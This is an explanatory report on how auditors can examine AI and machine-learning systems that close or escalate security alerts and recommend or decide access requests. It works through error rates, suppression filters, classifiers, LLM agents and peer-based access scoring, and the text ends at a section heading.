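# Auditing AI systems that triage security alerts and decide access requests

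## What these systems decide and what an audit must establish

Companies use machine learning, software that learns from past cases, to decide which warnings of a possible attack a person will review and who may use which system. An audit checks whether these decisions follow the company's rules and how often they are wrong. Auditors have long checked decisions made by people or by fixed rules. Machine learning systems are harder to audit because the calculation behind a decision often provides no reason that a person could compare with the company's rules.

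### Alerts and triage

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. It spends much of its day on alerts, which are notices from detection tools that some activity matches a suspicious pattern, such as a user logging in from Oslo an hour after logging in from Lagos, or an office laptop starting to run administrator commands at three in the morning. The SOC collects its alerts and logs in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which stores them and makes them searchable. Crowley (2026) asked SOC staff what sets off a response for *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, published by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Of those asked, 86% named alerts from the security software on laptops and servers, 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77% named reports from users.

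Triage is the first decision on an alert, whether to close it as harmless or escalate it for investigation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which Tier 1 analysts do the triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate what Tier 1 escalates, and Tier 3 analysts search for attackers that no alert has flagged. A Tier 1 analyst looks up the user, the machine and what both did recently, then either closes the alert with a short note or escalates it.

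Most alerts are harmless. Intezer (2026), a company that sells AI triage, analysed more than 25 million alerts and found that only about 2% of those for odd locations and impossible travel pointed to a real compromise. Mobile phones, overlapping security tools and VPNs (which make a user appear to be somewhere else) caused most of the false alarms. Triage tools take over part of the tedious work of checking alerts. Some score an alert by its resemblance to earlier ones. Newer ones use an LLM agent, a large language model that calls tools, such as log searches, in several steps before it answers. An automatic closure occurs when the software closes an alert without a person looking at it.

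### Access requests and access reviews

In an access request, a person or program asks for permission to use a system or data. For example, an accountant who moves to the payroll team picks the payroll role from a catalogue and types a reason. The request system looks up who has to approve, typically her manager and then the owner of the payroll system. The manager confirms that her new job needs the role. The owner checks the request against policy, such as a rule that nobody may both register a supplier and approve payments to that supplier. If both approve, an administrator or a script creates the permission, and a log records the request, the approvals and the date.

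Programs need permissions too. For example, a nightly backup job has to read the databases it copies, and the person responsible for the job normally requests that access. A machine-learning system can show the approver a recommendation or decide the request in the approver's place.

People tend to accumulate permissions. The accountant may keep her old role after the move because no one thinks to remove it. Companies therefore run access reviews, periodic checks of whether people should keep their permissions. A manager receives a list of her staff's permissions, perhaps every quarter, and marks each line "keep" or "remove". If she has several hundred lines and a deadline, she may well mark every line "keep". Here, too, software can suggest the answers or decide the easy ones itself.

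Access decisions can fail in two ways. A wrong grant gives access against policy, and a wrong refusal withholds access although policy allows it.

### Who audits, and the two questions they ask

Internal auditors work for the company but normally report to its board, not to the managers whose work they check. External auditors come from an outside firm and are often involved because the company's accounts depend on who can change the ledger or the payroll. Customers audit their suppliers, mostly by sending questionnaires or reading an external auditor's report. Regulators, such as banking supervisors, can demand records directly. Access to evidence varies a lot among these groups. An internal auditor can usually see the raw alerts, whereas a customer may see only a few pages of summary.

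An audit of these systems examines controls, the rules and mechanisms meant to prevent or catch errors. The auditor asks whether each control is well designed and whether it worked throughout the period under audit. Suppose a company requires a person to look at every alert from a payroll server before anyone closes it. The auditor reads the rule and the triage tool's settings to judge the design. She may find that the tool recognises payroll servers from an inventory that no one has updated since last year. The control's design is then inadequate, however diligently the analysts work. If the design is sound, she samples closed payroll alerts from every month of the period and looks for an analyst's decision on each.

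The question about the whole period is harder to answer for a learned system. The vendor may replace the model in June, or a SOC manager may loosen a threshold during a busy week. Attackers also change their habits. An auditor can therefore learn little about September from a careful test in March, even if the tool has the same name and interface in both months.

### Errors that nobody reports

Closed attack alerts and wrong grants of access are silent errors, meaning that nobody affected has reason to report them. When software closes an alert about a real attack, no analyst sees it, and the attacker has no reason to report it. An employee with more access than policy allows has no reason to give it back and may not know she has it. Needless escalations and wrong refusals do get reported, because analysts complain about the wasted time and an employee who can't work calls the help desk within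 the hour.

This skews what a company knows about its own tools. The SOC constantly hears about needless escalations but almost never about attacks whose alerts the software closed, so if it adjusts the triage software in response to complaints, each adjustment tends to make the software close more alerts. The same drift can happen with access decisions, where every complaint is a reason to grant more requests.

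A missing explanation does the most harm when the software closes an alert without telling anyone. If someone objects to a refused access request, a person reviews it and can judge it on its merits, even if the software gave no usable reason. Nobody reviews an alert that was closed silently, so the auditor has only the log and the rationale, meaning the text or list of factors that the system gives as the reason for its decision. If the rationale is empty or misleading, the auditor has to find the case among thousands of others and reopen it herself.

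Silent errors tend to surface late. In Prophet Security's *One-Third of Security Alerts Go Uninvestigated as AI Adoption Grows* (2026), a vendor survey of 250 IT and security professionals, 60% said that an alert nobody had investigated later became a material security incident. Intezer found that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents had begun as alerts labelled low-severity, which it estimates at about 50 real threats a year for a typical large company. It could count them only because it examined alerts that SOCs usually skip. Intezer sells this service, so its estimate deserves some suspicion.

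People miss these alerts too, largely because they never open them. *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (Crogl, 2026) reports a survey of 649 North American practitioners, conducted by the Ponemon Institute for the vendor Crogl. Their companies received an average of 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them. Prophet Security's respondents left 28% of alerts uninvestigated, while *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) gives 55% from a survey by Dropzone AI, another vendor. These companies all sell a remedy for the backlog and their figures disagree, but it seems safe to say that no human looks at a large share of alerts. Automatic closure therefore often replaces neglect rather than careful analysis. It still matters to an auditor, because an automatically closed alert counts as handled and no longer appears among the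 unread alerts that a manager can count.

### One company's alerts in numbers

A hypothetical company's detection tools produce 10,000 alerts a day, 50 of them from real attacks. Its triage software automatically closes 9,000 alerts, including 5 from real attacks that it closes by mistake. The other 1,000 go to analysts.

| | Attack-related | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed automatically | 5 | 8,995 | 9,000 |
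| Escalated to a person | 45 | 955 | 1,000 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of all alerts that belong to real attacks, is 50 / 10,000 = 0.5%. Two further measures describe the same five errors from different ends:

- **Miss rate**, the share of attack-related alerts that the software closed as harmless: 5 / 50 = 10%.
- **False omission rate**, the share of closed alerts that were in fact attack-related: 5 / 9,000 ≈ 0.06%, or one in 1,800.

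A vendor would rather quote the 0.06%, but the company's board should want to hear the 10%, which is the share of what the detection tools caught that the triage software then discarded. Both figures count alerts, and an attack often sets off several, so five closed alerts need not mean five missed attacks. Analysts may catch the same intruder through another alert, but the closed alert may also have been the only one.

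Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is misleading here because it rates the software below doing nothing. If the company switched off its software and closed all 10,000 alerts unread, it would be right about 9,950 of them, an accuracy of 99.5%, with a miss rate of 100%. The software gets 45 escalations and 8,995 closures right, an accuracy of 90.4%.

The cause is the low base rate, which can be far lower than 0.5%. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts belonged to true attacks, so closing every alert there would be about 99.99% accurate. They also cite Axelsson's older work on the base-rate fallacy, which explains that when attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. The same is true at the invented company, where 955 of the 1,000 alerts that reach analysts each day are harmless.

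Rapid7's *Helping us help you* (2025) puts the accuracy of the company's automatic triage at 99.93%. The figure is Rapid7's own, and the company sells SOC services. The triage may be excellent, but customers cannot tell from this figure because it comes with no miss rate, sample size or breakdown by type of error. If it covers every triage decision, the same accuracy would mean seven errors a day on the invented company's 10,000 alerts. The miss rate could then be anywhere from zero, if all seven were needless escalations, to 14%, if all seven were closed alerts from among the company's 50 attack-related ones. If the figure covers only closed alerts, the invented company's software scores slightly higher than Rapid7's, with 8,995 of 9,000 closures correct (99.94%), and still misses one attack-related alert in ten.

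The table also makes the audit look easier than it is, because it includes the number of closed alerts that belonged to attacks (5). In a real company nobody knows this number, and someone has to estimate it by sampling the closed alerts.

### How many SOCs use AI, and how far they trust it

Estimates of the share of SOCs that already use such tools range from about 40% to almost 80%. Vendors commissioned or sponsored the surveys, and each counts something slightly different. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, Bromiley (2026) reported on a second SANS poll. He works for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* covers a poll by the startup Strike48 from the second half of 2026.

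| Survey | Who answered | Vendor behind it | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowley | 444 SOC practitioners | Horizon3.ai (sponsor) | 79%, but 36% within a defined workflow |
| Bromiley | 536 practitioners, all at organisations that use or plan to use AI | Backslash (sponsor) | 78% |
| Prophet Security | 250 IT and security professionals | Prophet Security | 40% in daily SOC work |
| Infosecurity Magazine | 534 security and IT leaders | Strike48 | 74% have deployed AI agents |

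The most useful figure for an auditor is the gap in Crowley's row, the roughly 43% of respondents who use AI tools outside any defined procedure. Those SOCs have no written control whose design an auditor could assess. Bromiley's 78% excludes organisations with no interest in AI. Strike48's 74%, up from 36% in May, comes from leaders, who seem to see more order than their staff do. In Bromiley's survey, 50% of leaders reported a formal programme for managing AI risk, against 36% of practitioners. A lower figure from the vendor Flashpoint, 25%, circulated in October 2026. Palmer (2026), in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, applied it to security teams in general, but Gibson (2026), in *Threat intelligence teams turn to agentic AI as cyberthreats accelerate*, makes clear that the survey covered threat-intelligence teams, who study attackers and do not usually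 triage alerts.

Security practitioners use AI more than they trust it. In Bromiley's survey, 37% had confidence in AI to triage alerts without human involvement, and 30% had confidence in it to confirm that a threat is real. Among Strike48's respondents, 30% let their agents act with high or full autonomy, while 47% have people carry out the actions or approve them beforehand. Before trusting an agent to act alone, 53% of Strike48's respondents would want a full audit trail of every action and the data behind it. Some of this caution comes from experience. In Bromiley's survey, 63% reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier, and about two-thirds said that AI guidance had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year.

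The surveys contain very little about access decisions. Maxim Deweerdt, a SANS instructor, remarks in Crowley's report that identity, the field that covers access rights, comes up only once in the report, and only in passing.

Few SOCs measure the errors that no one reports. Bromiley found that 45% of practitioners track the time and money that AI saves, but only 25% track recall, the share of real threats that the AI caught. Recall is 100% minus the miss rate, so the invented company's recall is 90%. Forty-seven percent of practitioners trust vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit, up from 27% the year before. In an interview for Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley advised checking a tool's output "in proportion to what being wrong costs you". By that rule, closed alerts deserve the most checking, because threats the software misses there go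 unreported.

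## Tracing how an alert is closed or escalated

To explain why an alert never reached an analyst, an auditor has to find the step that stopped it. The triage tool may have closed the alert, a filter may have removed it before it reached the tool, or the tool may have ranked it so low that the shift ended before anyone opened it. Triage tools come in three designs. Some apply fixed rules, some use a classifier (a model that learns from analysts' past verdicts to sort alerts into categories), and the newest use LLM agents that search the logs and write a verdict.

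Suppose an accountant's account logs in from Lagos at nine in the morning and from Oslo at ten, the second time on an unfamiliar laptop. The cities are almost 6,000 km apart, so she could not have travelled between them in that time. She may have switched on a VPN on a new laptop, or someone else may have her password. The detection tool raises the same alert in either case.

### Filters before triage

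Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression rules among the habits that people fall into under a steady stream of false alarms. For example, an analyst may have written a rule last spring, when staff began using a VPN with an exit in Oslo, that discards every impossible-travel alert involving the VPN's address. If the ten o'clock login came through that VPN, the rule discards the alert before it reaches the triage tool, so no test of the tool will reveal the loss.

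Products differ in what record they keep of a suppressed alert. Microsoft's documentation for its endpoint security tool, which monitors laptops and servers, describes rules with conditions such as a file name or an IP address. When an alert meets all the conditions, the rule either resolves it, which leaves it in the list of resolved alerts, or hides it from the entire system. An auditor can sample resolved alerts, but for hidden ones she can only read the rule and work out from the raw logs what it would have matched. Some newer rules reclassify the alert as a "behavior" record, according to itelio's *New built in alert tuning rules for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, a copy of a Microsoft notice. These records don't open an incident or appear in the queue, but analysts can still search for them.

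Another filter can keep login alerts from reaching analysts. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection flags risky logins and sends its alerts to the Defender portal, where analysts work. According to Microsoft's documentation, a setting in the portal admits only some of these alerts by default. The accountant's alert could therefore exist in Entra ID Protection and never appear in Defender. An AI agent later in the process does not fix this. Microsoft's training page for its phishing triage agent says the agent does not classify alerts that tuning rules have suppressed.

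The simplest check is to compare the number of alerts with the number of entries in the triage log. If a company's detection tools produced 10,000 alerts in a day and the log held only 9,400 entries, filters removed the other 600, and the auditor needs to see the filtering rules.

### Fixed rules and severity scores

In the oldest design, a person writes the triage rule. The invented company's rule might give a login alert 40 points for impossible travel, 30 for an unfamiliar laptop and 30 for an account with administrator rights, and close any alert that scores below 60. The accountant's login scores 70 and goes to an analyst. If the SOC manager had raised the threshold to 75 during a busy week, the software would have closed the alert.

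The inputs are a few fields from the alert and perhaps a list of administrators. Someone set the points for each sign based on how dangerous they thought it was, and nothing is learned from data. After a few years, it may be hard to find out who set them. The analyst sees a score and the names of the rules that contributed to it. An auditor can recalculate the score by hand if the company kept the version of the rule that was in force at the time of the alert.

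Many SOCs use the score only to sort the queue, so the real threshold depends on how far analysts get before they run out of time. They may reach alerts with 40 points on a quiet Sunday but stop at 75 on Monday. Ranking can cause analysts to miss many attacks this way, even if no rule closes an alert. *CT0* (2026), which tests a machine-learning model on several security tasks, replayed about 1.59 million alerts from a public dataset of staged attacks, grouped them into 47,064 records, and assumed that analysts could review a quarter of the groups each hour. The model's ranking placed only 6.0% of the attack-related groups within that quarter, compared with 42.4% when the groups were ranked by a simple count.

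A random draw would have caught about 25%, so the learned ranking did worse than chance. The model had mainly alert signatures and rough counts to work with, and *CT0* treats the result as evidence against triage on so little information. But even the simple count left more than half of the attack-related groups unread. An auditor who finds no automatic closures in a SOC should still ask how far down the queue the analysts read.

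### Classifiers trained on past verdicts

In *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) describe a classifier that the security company Sophos uses in the SOC it runs for its customers. AACT predicts whether an analyst would place an alert in an investigation, the file in which Sophos analysts collect everything about a suspected attack before they notify the customer. If the predicted likelihood is low enough, AACT closes the alert before it enters the analysts' queue.

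AACT first assigns the alert to a category, using the detection rule that raised it or its title. One sample alert in the paper has the title "Unfamiliar sign-in properties", which would suit the accountant's login. The software then looks up how analysts have recently treated alerts in that category, and alerts that involve the same account, machine or address. Its main inputs are rates of this kind:

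investigation rate = alerts placed in an investigation / alerts resolved

AACT computes these rates over the past 1, 7 and 30 days. It calculates category rates both for the individual customer and for all customers together. It also computes similar rates for alerts that analysts labelled malicious. When an alert names several accounts or addresses, AACT uses the highest rate among them. Other inputs include the time since the category last appeared and how late in a typical attack the reported technique occurs.

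Suppose the company's analysts resolved 40 unfamiliar-login alerts in the past 30 days and investigated two of them, a rate of 5%. That rate alone would suggest the accountant's alert is harmless. But the Oslo address also appeared in an alert yesterday afternoon, which an analyst investigated. The address therefore has a one-day investigation rate of 100%, which raises the score.

A gradient-boosting model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, turns these inputs into a score between 0 and 1. It learns from analysts' actions, which don't perfectly indicate which alerts were attacks. Sophos had 1,202,868 alerts from six months. AACT had already closed 728,834 of them, and Turcotte and colleagues left these out so that the model would not learn from its own decisions. Analysts had investigated 161,886 of the remaining 474,034.

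The threshold matters more than the choice of algorithm. At a threshold of 0.5, the model missed about 22% of the alerts that analysts had investigated. Another threshold reduced misses to 1.5%, but the model then removed only 34% of the alerts in the test data, which already excluded those closed automatically at an earlier stage. Turcotte and colleagues explain that the choice depends on the miss rate the user is willing to accept. An auditor should find out who accepted the miss rate and whether that person also saw the share of alerts removed.

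AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts in six months of live use. It cut the number shown to analysts by 61%, with a miss rate of 1.36%, which Turcotte and colleagues estimate as less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. They measured the miss rate by sending analysts a sample of the alerts AACT would otherwise have closed, spread across the categories.

Analysts see a threat score from 0 to 10 and the factors that contributed most to it. One alert in the paper scored 9.2, largely because analysts had investigated a high share of similar alerts at that customer and elsewhere. Sophos also wants the display to explain why an alert was closed, but someone has to open the closed alert to see the explanation.

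Microsoft built a classifier on similar data but gave it less power (Freitas and Gharib, 2024, *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*). It only suggests a grade for each incident, which is a group of related alerts. The grade is true positive for a real attack, false positive for a false alarm, or benign positive for an incident that is only informational. The classifier's inputs include the customer, the detector, the severity and 67 numerical features. Microsoft retrains it weekly on the grades that customers' analysts gave to past incidents and runs it on new ones every 15 minutes.

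The software compresses all these inputs into about 40 combined values, which a random forest (a large set of decision trees) uses to pick the grade. Each value mixes many inputs, so an analyst could not read it as a reason for the grade. Instead, she gets the suggested grade and up to five similar past incidents. If the accountant's login resembles a dozen that her colleagues graded as benign, she will probably see some of those.

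Microsoft shows the analyst a suggested grade only when it expects such grades to be right at least 90% of the time, which covers 41% of incidents. The analyst gets no suggested grade for the rest, quite possibly including the accountant's login.

The paper's test shows why an auditor should recalculate reported error rates. In one region, 1,149 of 9,160 test incidents were real attacks according to the customers' grades. The model graded 220 of these as benign or false positives. Freitas and Gharib call this kind of error rare, at 2.4% of all incidents, but the model got 19% of the attacks wrong. At the invented company, the same change of denominator turns an error rate of 0.06% into a miss rate of 10%. The live system uses a stricter threshold than the test did, so analysts probably see fewer of these errors.

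Customers confirmed, rather than dismissed, 89% of the recommendations. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because an analyst who trusts the tool will also confirm its mistakes.

### How a model learns past mistakes

A model that learns from past closures also learns the analysts' mistakes. Suppose the analyst had wrongly closed the alert on the Oslo address yesterday. The address would then have a one-day investigation rate of 0% instead of 100%, and the accountant's login would look like another false alarm. Retraining would not help, because the earlier alert would still be labeled "benign".

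AACT updates its counts of analysts' actions within five minutes, so a wrong verdict can lower the score of the next alert long before anyone retrains the model. During the six months of live use, Turcotte and colleagues found two security incidents that the system missed entirely and that no other alert caught. Both misses stemmed from alerts that analysts had mislabelled. Customers report most wrong labels, and Sophos then corrects them, but customers can't report an attack that nobody has noticed. Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to verdicts from experienced analysts or verdicts on which several analysts agree.

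The measured miss rate is also too low when AACT and the analysts make the same mistakes. Analysts judge the sampled closures, so the 1.36% counts only cases where they disagreed with AACT. If both take an attack for a false alarm, the closure counts as correct. Turcotte and colleagues also tested AACT on a public dataset of simulated attacks, whose creators knew which alerts were real, and its miss rate was about 9%. The two figures are not directly comparable because the alerts and the threshold were different, but the 9% does not depend on anyone's triage decisions.

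When an alert category is new to a customer, AACT sets its investigation rate to zero, the same value as for a category that analysts always close. The rate alone therefore can't distinguish the two, though other inputs, such as the number of recent alerts, may. An auditor can check whether the first few alerts in each new category were closed or escalated.

Microsoft's training data has its own weaknesses. SOCs do not agree on what a benign positive is, and Freitas and Gharib trace most of the 81% of errors that involved this grade to the lack of a standard definition. Analysts also leave many incidents ungraded, so the model learns only from the graded ones. When grades conflict, Microsoft uses the majority grade and sensibly counts ties as attacks, but the training data can still lose the grade of a lone analyst who recognised an attack.

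### LLM agents that search and write a verdict

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides the investigation of an alert among several LLM agents. An orchestrator manages the process, and a behaviour-analysis agent chooses which written procedures apply to the alert. Evidence agents follow those procedures and call search tools, for example to retrieve a user's record or recent logins. A reasoning agent then compares the findings and issues the verdict. In the published version, the SOC's knowledge is in the written instructions, and the model has not been trained on the SOC's past verdicts.

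The accountant's login could go to either of two procedures. The one for Office 365 logins takes the risk score that the detection tool assigned and searches for recent high-risk activity by the same account. Its closing rule is short:

- If the score is 1,000 or less, the alert needs no action, whatever the search found.
- If the score is above 1,000 but the search found no recent high-risk activity, the alert needs no action.
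- If the score is above 1,000 and the search found such activity, CORTEX escalates the alert.

This is a fixed rule inside an AI system, and someone chose the figure of 1,000. The procedure for impossible travel relies more on the model's judgment. An agent retrieves recent logins, compares distance and time within an eight-hour window, and considers innocent explanations such as a VPN. In an example from the paper, logins from London and New York 30 minutes apart lead to an escalation. Logins from Lagos and Oslo probably would too, unless the agent accepted a VPN as the explanation.

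CORTEX escalates an alert if any of the chosen procedures requires it. The accountant's alert will therefore probably be escalated if the impossible-travel procedure is among them. If CORTEX applies only the Office 365 procedure and the account has done nothing else suspicious, the alert needs no action under the rule, however implausible the travel. An auditor should check which procedures ran before reading the reasoning.

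The choice of searches matters just as much, because a verdict may rest on only a few. CORTEX made an average of 3.1 tool calls per alert. For the Office 365 rule, "no recent high-risk activity" means that a query returned zero rows, but a query with a misspelt account name also returns zero rows. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) found with its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, that agents often treat an empty result as grounds for closing an alert. The auditor needs the query text and the number of records returned, because a summary such as "no suspicious activity found" doesn't show whether the query was faulty or there was nothing to find.

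Software can also learn which searches to make. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, trained an assistant on past investigations to suggest which evidence an analyst should examine, leaving the verdict to the analyst. Its value in practice is uncertain because it learned from simulated analysts and the 13 people who tried it were not SOC staff. A tool trained on real analysts would presumably also learn to leave out evidence they never check.

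CORTEX treats missing information inconsistently. When someone creates or changes a user account and the agent cannot find the user's record, the rule is to take no action. When someone adds a new login method and the age of the account is unknown, the rule is to escalate. CORTEX also labels alerts with insufficient evidence "undetermined" and counts them as needing no action. This may make operational sense, since escalating every unclear alert would fill the queue again. But a SOC manager who reads that an alert needed no action will probably assume that the system found an innocent explanation.

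Attackers can influence some of the text that the model reads, and Wei and colleagues name this among the weaknesses of their system.

CORTEX reached an F1 score of 0.78 for alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. F1 combines the share of real cases a system catches with the share of its escalations that are justified. Wei and colleagues also report that false positives fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, but they calculate this figure on the alerts that the system judged to need no action. Taken literally, that would mean one in seven of those verdicts was wrong, a much more worrying claim than they seem to intend. They list recall among their measures but give no figure for it, so the paper does not establish a miss rate.

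CORTEX took a median of 152 seconds per alert, compared with 45 for the single agent. At the invented company's 10,000 alerts a day, CORTEX would need about 18 copies running around the clock. Processing times like these are a reason to put fast filters in front of an agent, and those filters then settle many alerts that the agent never examines.

After an alert is closed or escalated, an analyst can read a report with the verdict, the reasoning and a summary. For escalated alerts, the report also lists the accounts and addresses involved. CORTEX also logs its tool calls. The report is much easier to read than a list of investigation rates, but the auditor still has to test whether the stated reasons produced the verdict.

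### Recommendation or decision

To tell whether the software recommends or decides, an auditor can check what happens to an alert if nobody acts. This is more useful than the vendor's label, which may be assistant, copilot or autonomous agent. The software has made a recommendation if the accountant's alert stays open until an analyst deals with it, but a decision if the alert closes, even if an analyst could have reversed it.

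| System | What it produces | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression rule | A resolved or hidden alert | The alert stays out of the queue |
| AACT, score below the threshold | A closed alert | The alert stays closed |
| Copilot guided response | A suggested grade | The incident stays open |
| Microsoft's triage agent | A verdict with a written rationale | False alarms stay resolved, malicious alerts wait for an analyst |
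| CORTEX | A report with a verdict | It depends on how the SOC connects it |

Microsoft sells both tools that suggest a grade and tools that close alerts under the Security Copilot name, so an auditor who hears that a company "uses Copilot for triage" can't tell whether the software closes alerts. Guided response only suggests a grade. The newer triage agent "autonomously classifies and resolves alerts", according to Microsoft's product page. It began with phishing reports, where Microsoft (2026) claims it identifies 6.5 times as many malicious alerts as analysts working alone. Microsoft's documentation says that a preview version also handles some identity and cloud alerts, so it may soon handle a login like the accountant's.

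Whether CORTEX decides to close an alert or only recommends it depends on its settings. One of its tools can write a status to the incident record. CORTEX decides if the SOC lets a "no action" verdict set that status to closed, and recommends if the verdict only appears beside an open ticket.

In an overloaded SOC, analysts may never open an incident that a tool has labeled benign, so the tool's recommendation can have much the same effect as a decision. However, the incident stays on the open list, where an auditor can sample it.

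The same test works for settings. Microsoft's *New Built-in Alert Tuning Rules optimize your incident and alert queues* (2026) gave administrators from 25 January to 5 February 2026 to review a set of suppression rules and opt out, after which the rules took effect for everyone who had not. McCann's *Microsoft Rolls Out New Defender XDR Alert Tuning to Ease SOC Fatigue* (2026) reported that the rules covered 12 types of low-severity or informational alert from Microsoft's email and collaboration security product. According to itelio, rules for endpoint alerts followed on 18 February, also active by default. Administrators can inspect the rules and switch them off at any time. If they missed the notices, their company has been suppressing alerts since February under default rules that nobody there approved, and an auditor will find no record of approval.

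## Tracing how an access request is decided

Companies normally have a written policy on who may access what, so an auditor tracing an access request can compare the request with that policy. Much of the software that advises on requests bases its recommendations on what access similar employees already have, how risky the request seems, or what approvers decided in the past, without using the policy. Some newer systems give a language model both the policy and the request.

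### Roles and attributes

*Machine Learning in Access Control* (Nobi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes two common forms of access policy. In role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to a role and assigns people to it. A payroll role might let its holders read salaries and enter overtime. In attribute-based access control, a rule checks facts about the person, the resource and the circumstances. A rule might let anyone in the payroll department open salary records from a company laptop. An auditor can check either kind of policy by hand, because the same inputs always give the same answer.

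The accountant's manager and the payroll system's owner still have to decide whether she gets the role. Once she has it, a fixed rule checks her role each time she opens a salary record. Under attribute-based control, she may not need to ask for access, because the rule lets her in as soon as someone changes her department field. The auditor then has to find out who can edit that field.

Machine learning mostly enters at the request, and again at the access review.

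### Recommendations based on colleagues' access

The simplest learned advice compares the requester with her peers:

peer share = peers who hold the permission / all peers

Suppose the payroll team has 20 other members, and 18 of them hold a permission to export employees' bank details. The accountant requests the same permission. The peer share is 18 / 20 = 90%, so the tool recommends granting her request.

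Several vendors document this method in their products but differ on who counts as a peer. In One Identity's *Configuring peer group analysis for requests*, peers are people with the same manager or in the same department, and the default threshold is 90%. In Ping Identity's *Recommendations*, administrators can choose the attributes that make people similar, such as job title and location, and the reviewer sees a short reason, such as that only 9% of similar users have the access. In SailPoint's *Access Recommendations*, the software groups people by the permissions they already share and shows a thumbs-up if more than 70% of the group has the access.

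| Product | Used for | Effect of a 90% peer share |
|---|---|---|
| One Identity, peer analysis alone | Access requests | The software grants the request |
| One Identity, approval recommendation | Access requests | The request sits exactly on the threshold for one of six criteria |
| SailPoint | Access requests and access reviews | The approver or reviewer sees a thumbs-up |
| Ping Identity | Access requests and access reviews | It depends on where administrators set the thresholds |

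One Identity's manual contradicts itself on how to treat the accountant's 90%. The instructions for setting up approval recommendations require "at least 90 percent", but the list of criteria requires a share higher than the threshold. Under the second rule, her request would go to a person. An auditor can find out which rule the system applies by submitting a test request with a share exactly at the threshold.

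### How excess access spreads

The peer share only measures how common a permission is among colleagues, so it can't show whether the job requires it. Suppose only 3 of the 18 holders prepare salary payments and need the bank details. The tool still counts all 18, including the 15 who received the permission two years ago for a weekend of data migration and never had it removed.

Once the accountant has the permission, 19 of 21 team members (90.5%) hold it. The next newcomer's request therefore meets One Identity's threshold even on the stricter reading, and granting it brings the count to 20 of 22. Each wrong grant makes the next one look more normal, and no one on the team has a reason to complain.

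The count can also cause wrong refusals. If the company removed the permission from everyone except the three people who need it, the peer share would drop to about 15%. SailPoint's software would then recommend against giving it to a fourth person hired to prepare payments, although her job plainly requires it. One Identity recommends refusal when there are no peers, which can affect programs such as a backup job, since it may have no manager or department to compare it with.

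SailPoint's way of forming groups is also circular, because the software groups people by the permissions they share. The accountant's leftover access from her old job may keep her in a group with her former colleagues. Most of that group will hold the old role, so at the next access review her manager will see a thumbs-up for keeping it. If the software groups her with the payroll team instead, the old role will look rare and get a thumbs-down. Peer comparison can therefore catch one person's leftover access, unless the whole team has it too.

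SailPoint also uses peer analysis to suggest access before anyone requests it. The software shows each user up to 15 suggested permissions, sometimes with the percentage of similar teammates who have them. It leaves out access that is very common or very rare across the organisation, and by default it restricts suggestions by location. Even so, it can suggest that the accountant request access to the bank details, then use the same kind of comparison to recommend that her manager approve the request. SailPoint states that the recommendations are only guidance and that approvers remain responsible, but on another product page it advertises an option to approve low-risk access automatically.

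### Risk scores that approve, refer or refuse

Risk-scoring software adds up points for warning signs and compares the total with one or more thresholds. The invented company might add 0.3 if a request is for salary data, 0.3 if the requester's account had a recent suspicious login, and 0.2 if the requester is a contractor. It could approve requests that score below 0.4, refuse those above 0.7, and have a person decide the rest. The accountant's request for salary data scores 0.3, so the software approves it. If she makes the same request the day after the logins from Lagos and Oslo, it scores 0.6, so a person decides.

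Microsoft documents a similar process for access requests, except that the risk level can only send a request for further review. When someone requests a package of permissions, Microsoft's software looks up the person's current risk level in Entra ID Protection, the product that flags risky logins. If the level matches one the administrator has selected, such as medium or high, the software adds an approver before the usual ones. A false alarm about the accountant's VPN would delay her request for the role but wouldn't reject it.

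One Identity's approval recommendation combines a risk score with other criteria. The software recommends granting a request only if all six hold:

- The peer share is high enough.
- The requested item belongs to the same functional area as the person's department.
- Granting it would break no compliance rule.
- The person's risk index, including the requested item, is below 0.5 by default.
- Approvers granted more than half of the earlier requests for the same item, again by default.
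- The person already has more permissions than the average employee.

A compliance rule might forbid anyone from both registering suppliers and approving payments to them. Checking a request against such rules comes closest to testing whether it fits the company's policy, which is what an auditor wants to know. The approval rate mostly measures how approvers behave, and a manager who approves everything raises it.

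The last criterion fails a new employee with few permissions and passes someone who has accumulated access over ten years, the opposite of what a company would expect if it wants people to hold only the access they need. One Identity limits the damage by sending a request to a person whenever the software recommends refusal or reaches no clear result. Grants can go through automatically, so an auditor should sample those.

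Salesforce's *Smarter Access Governance* describes software that evaluates policy and risk for each access request, including the person's role, the context of the request and past behaviour. The software then approves the request at once, rejects it with no further action, or sends it to the manager, the system owner or both. In Salesforce's examples, an analyst gets a dashboard that fits her role, while a contractor's request for financial records at an unusual hour goes to a person. Approved access expires after a set time, and a scheduled job removes it.

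The expiry date is the best part of the design, because it limits how long a wrong grant lasts even if nobody notices the mistake. The rejection path is weaker, since an employee refused by mistake has to find someone to appeal to. Salesforce presents the flow as an illustration, gives no scoring formula or error rates, and doesn't claim to run its own approvals this way, so the article is poor evidence that such a system works.

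### Policies and classifiers learned from access logs

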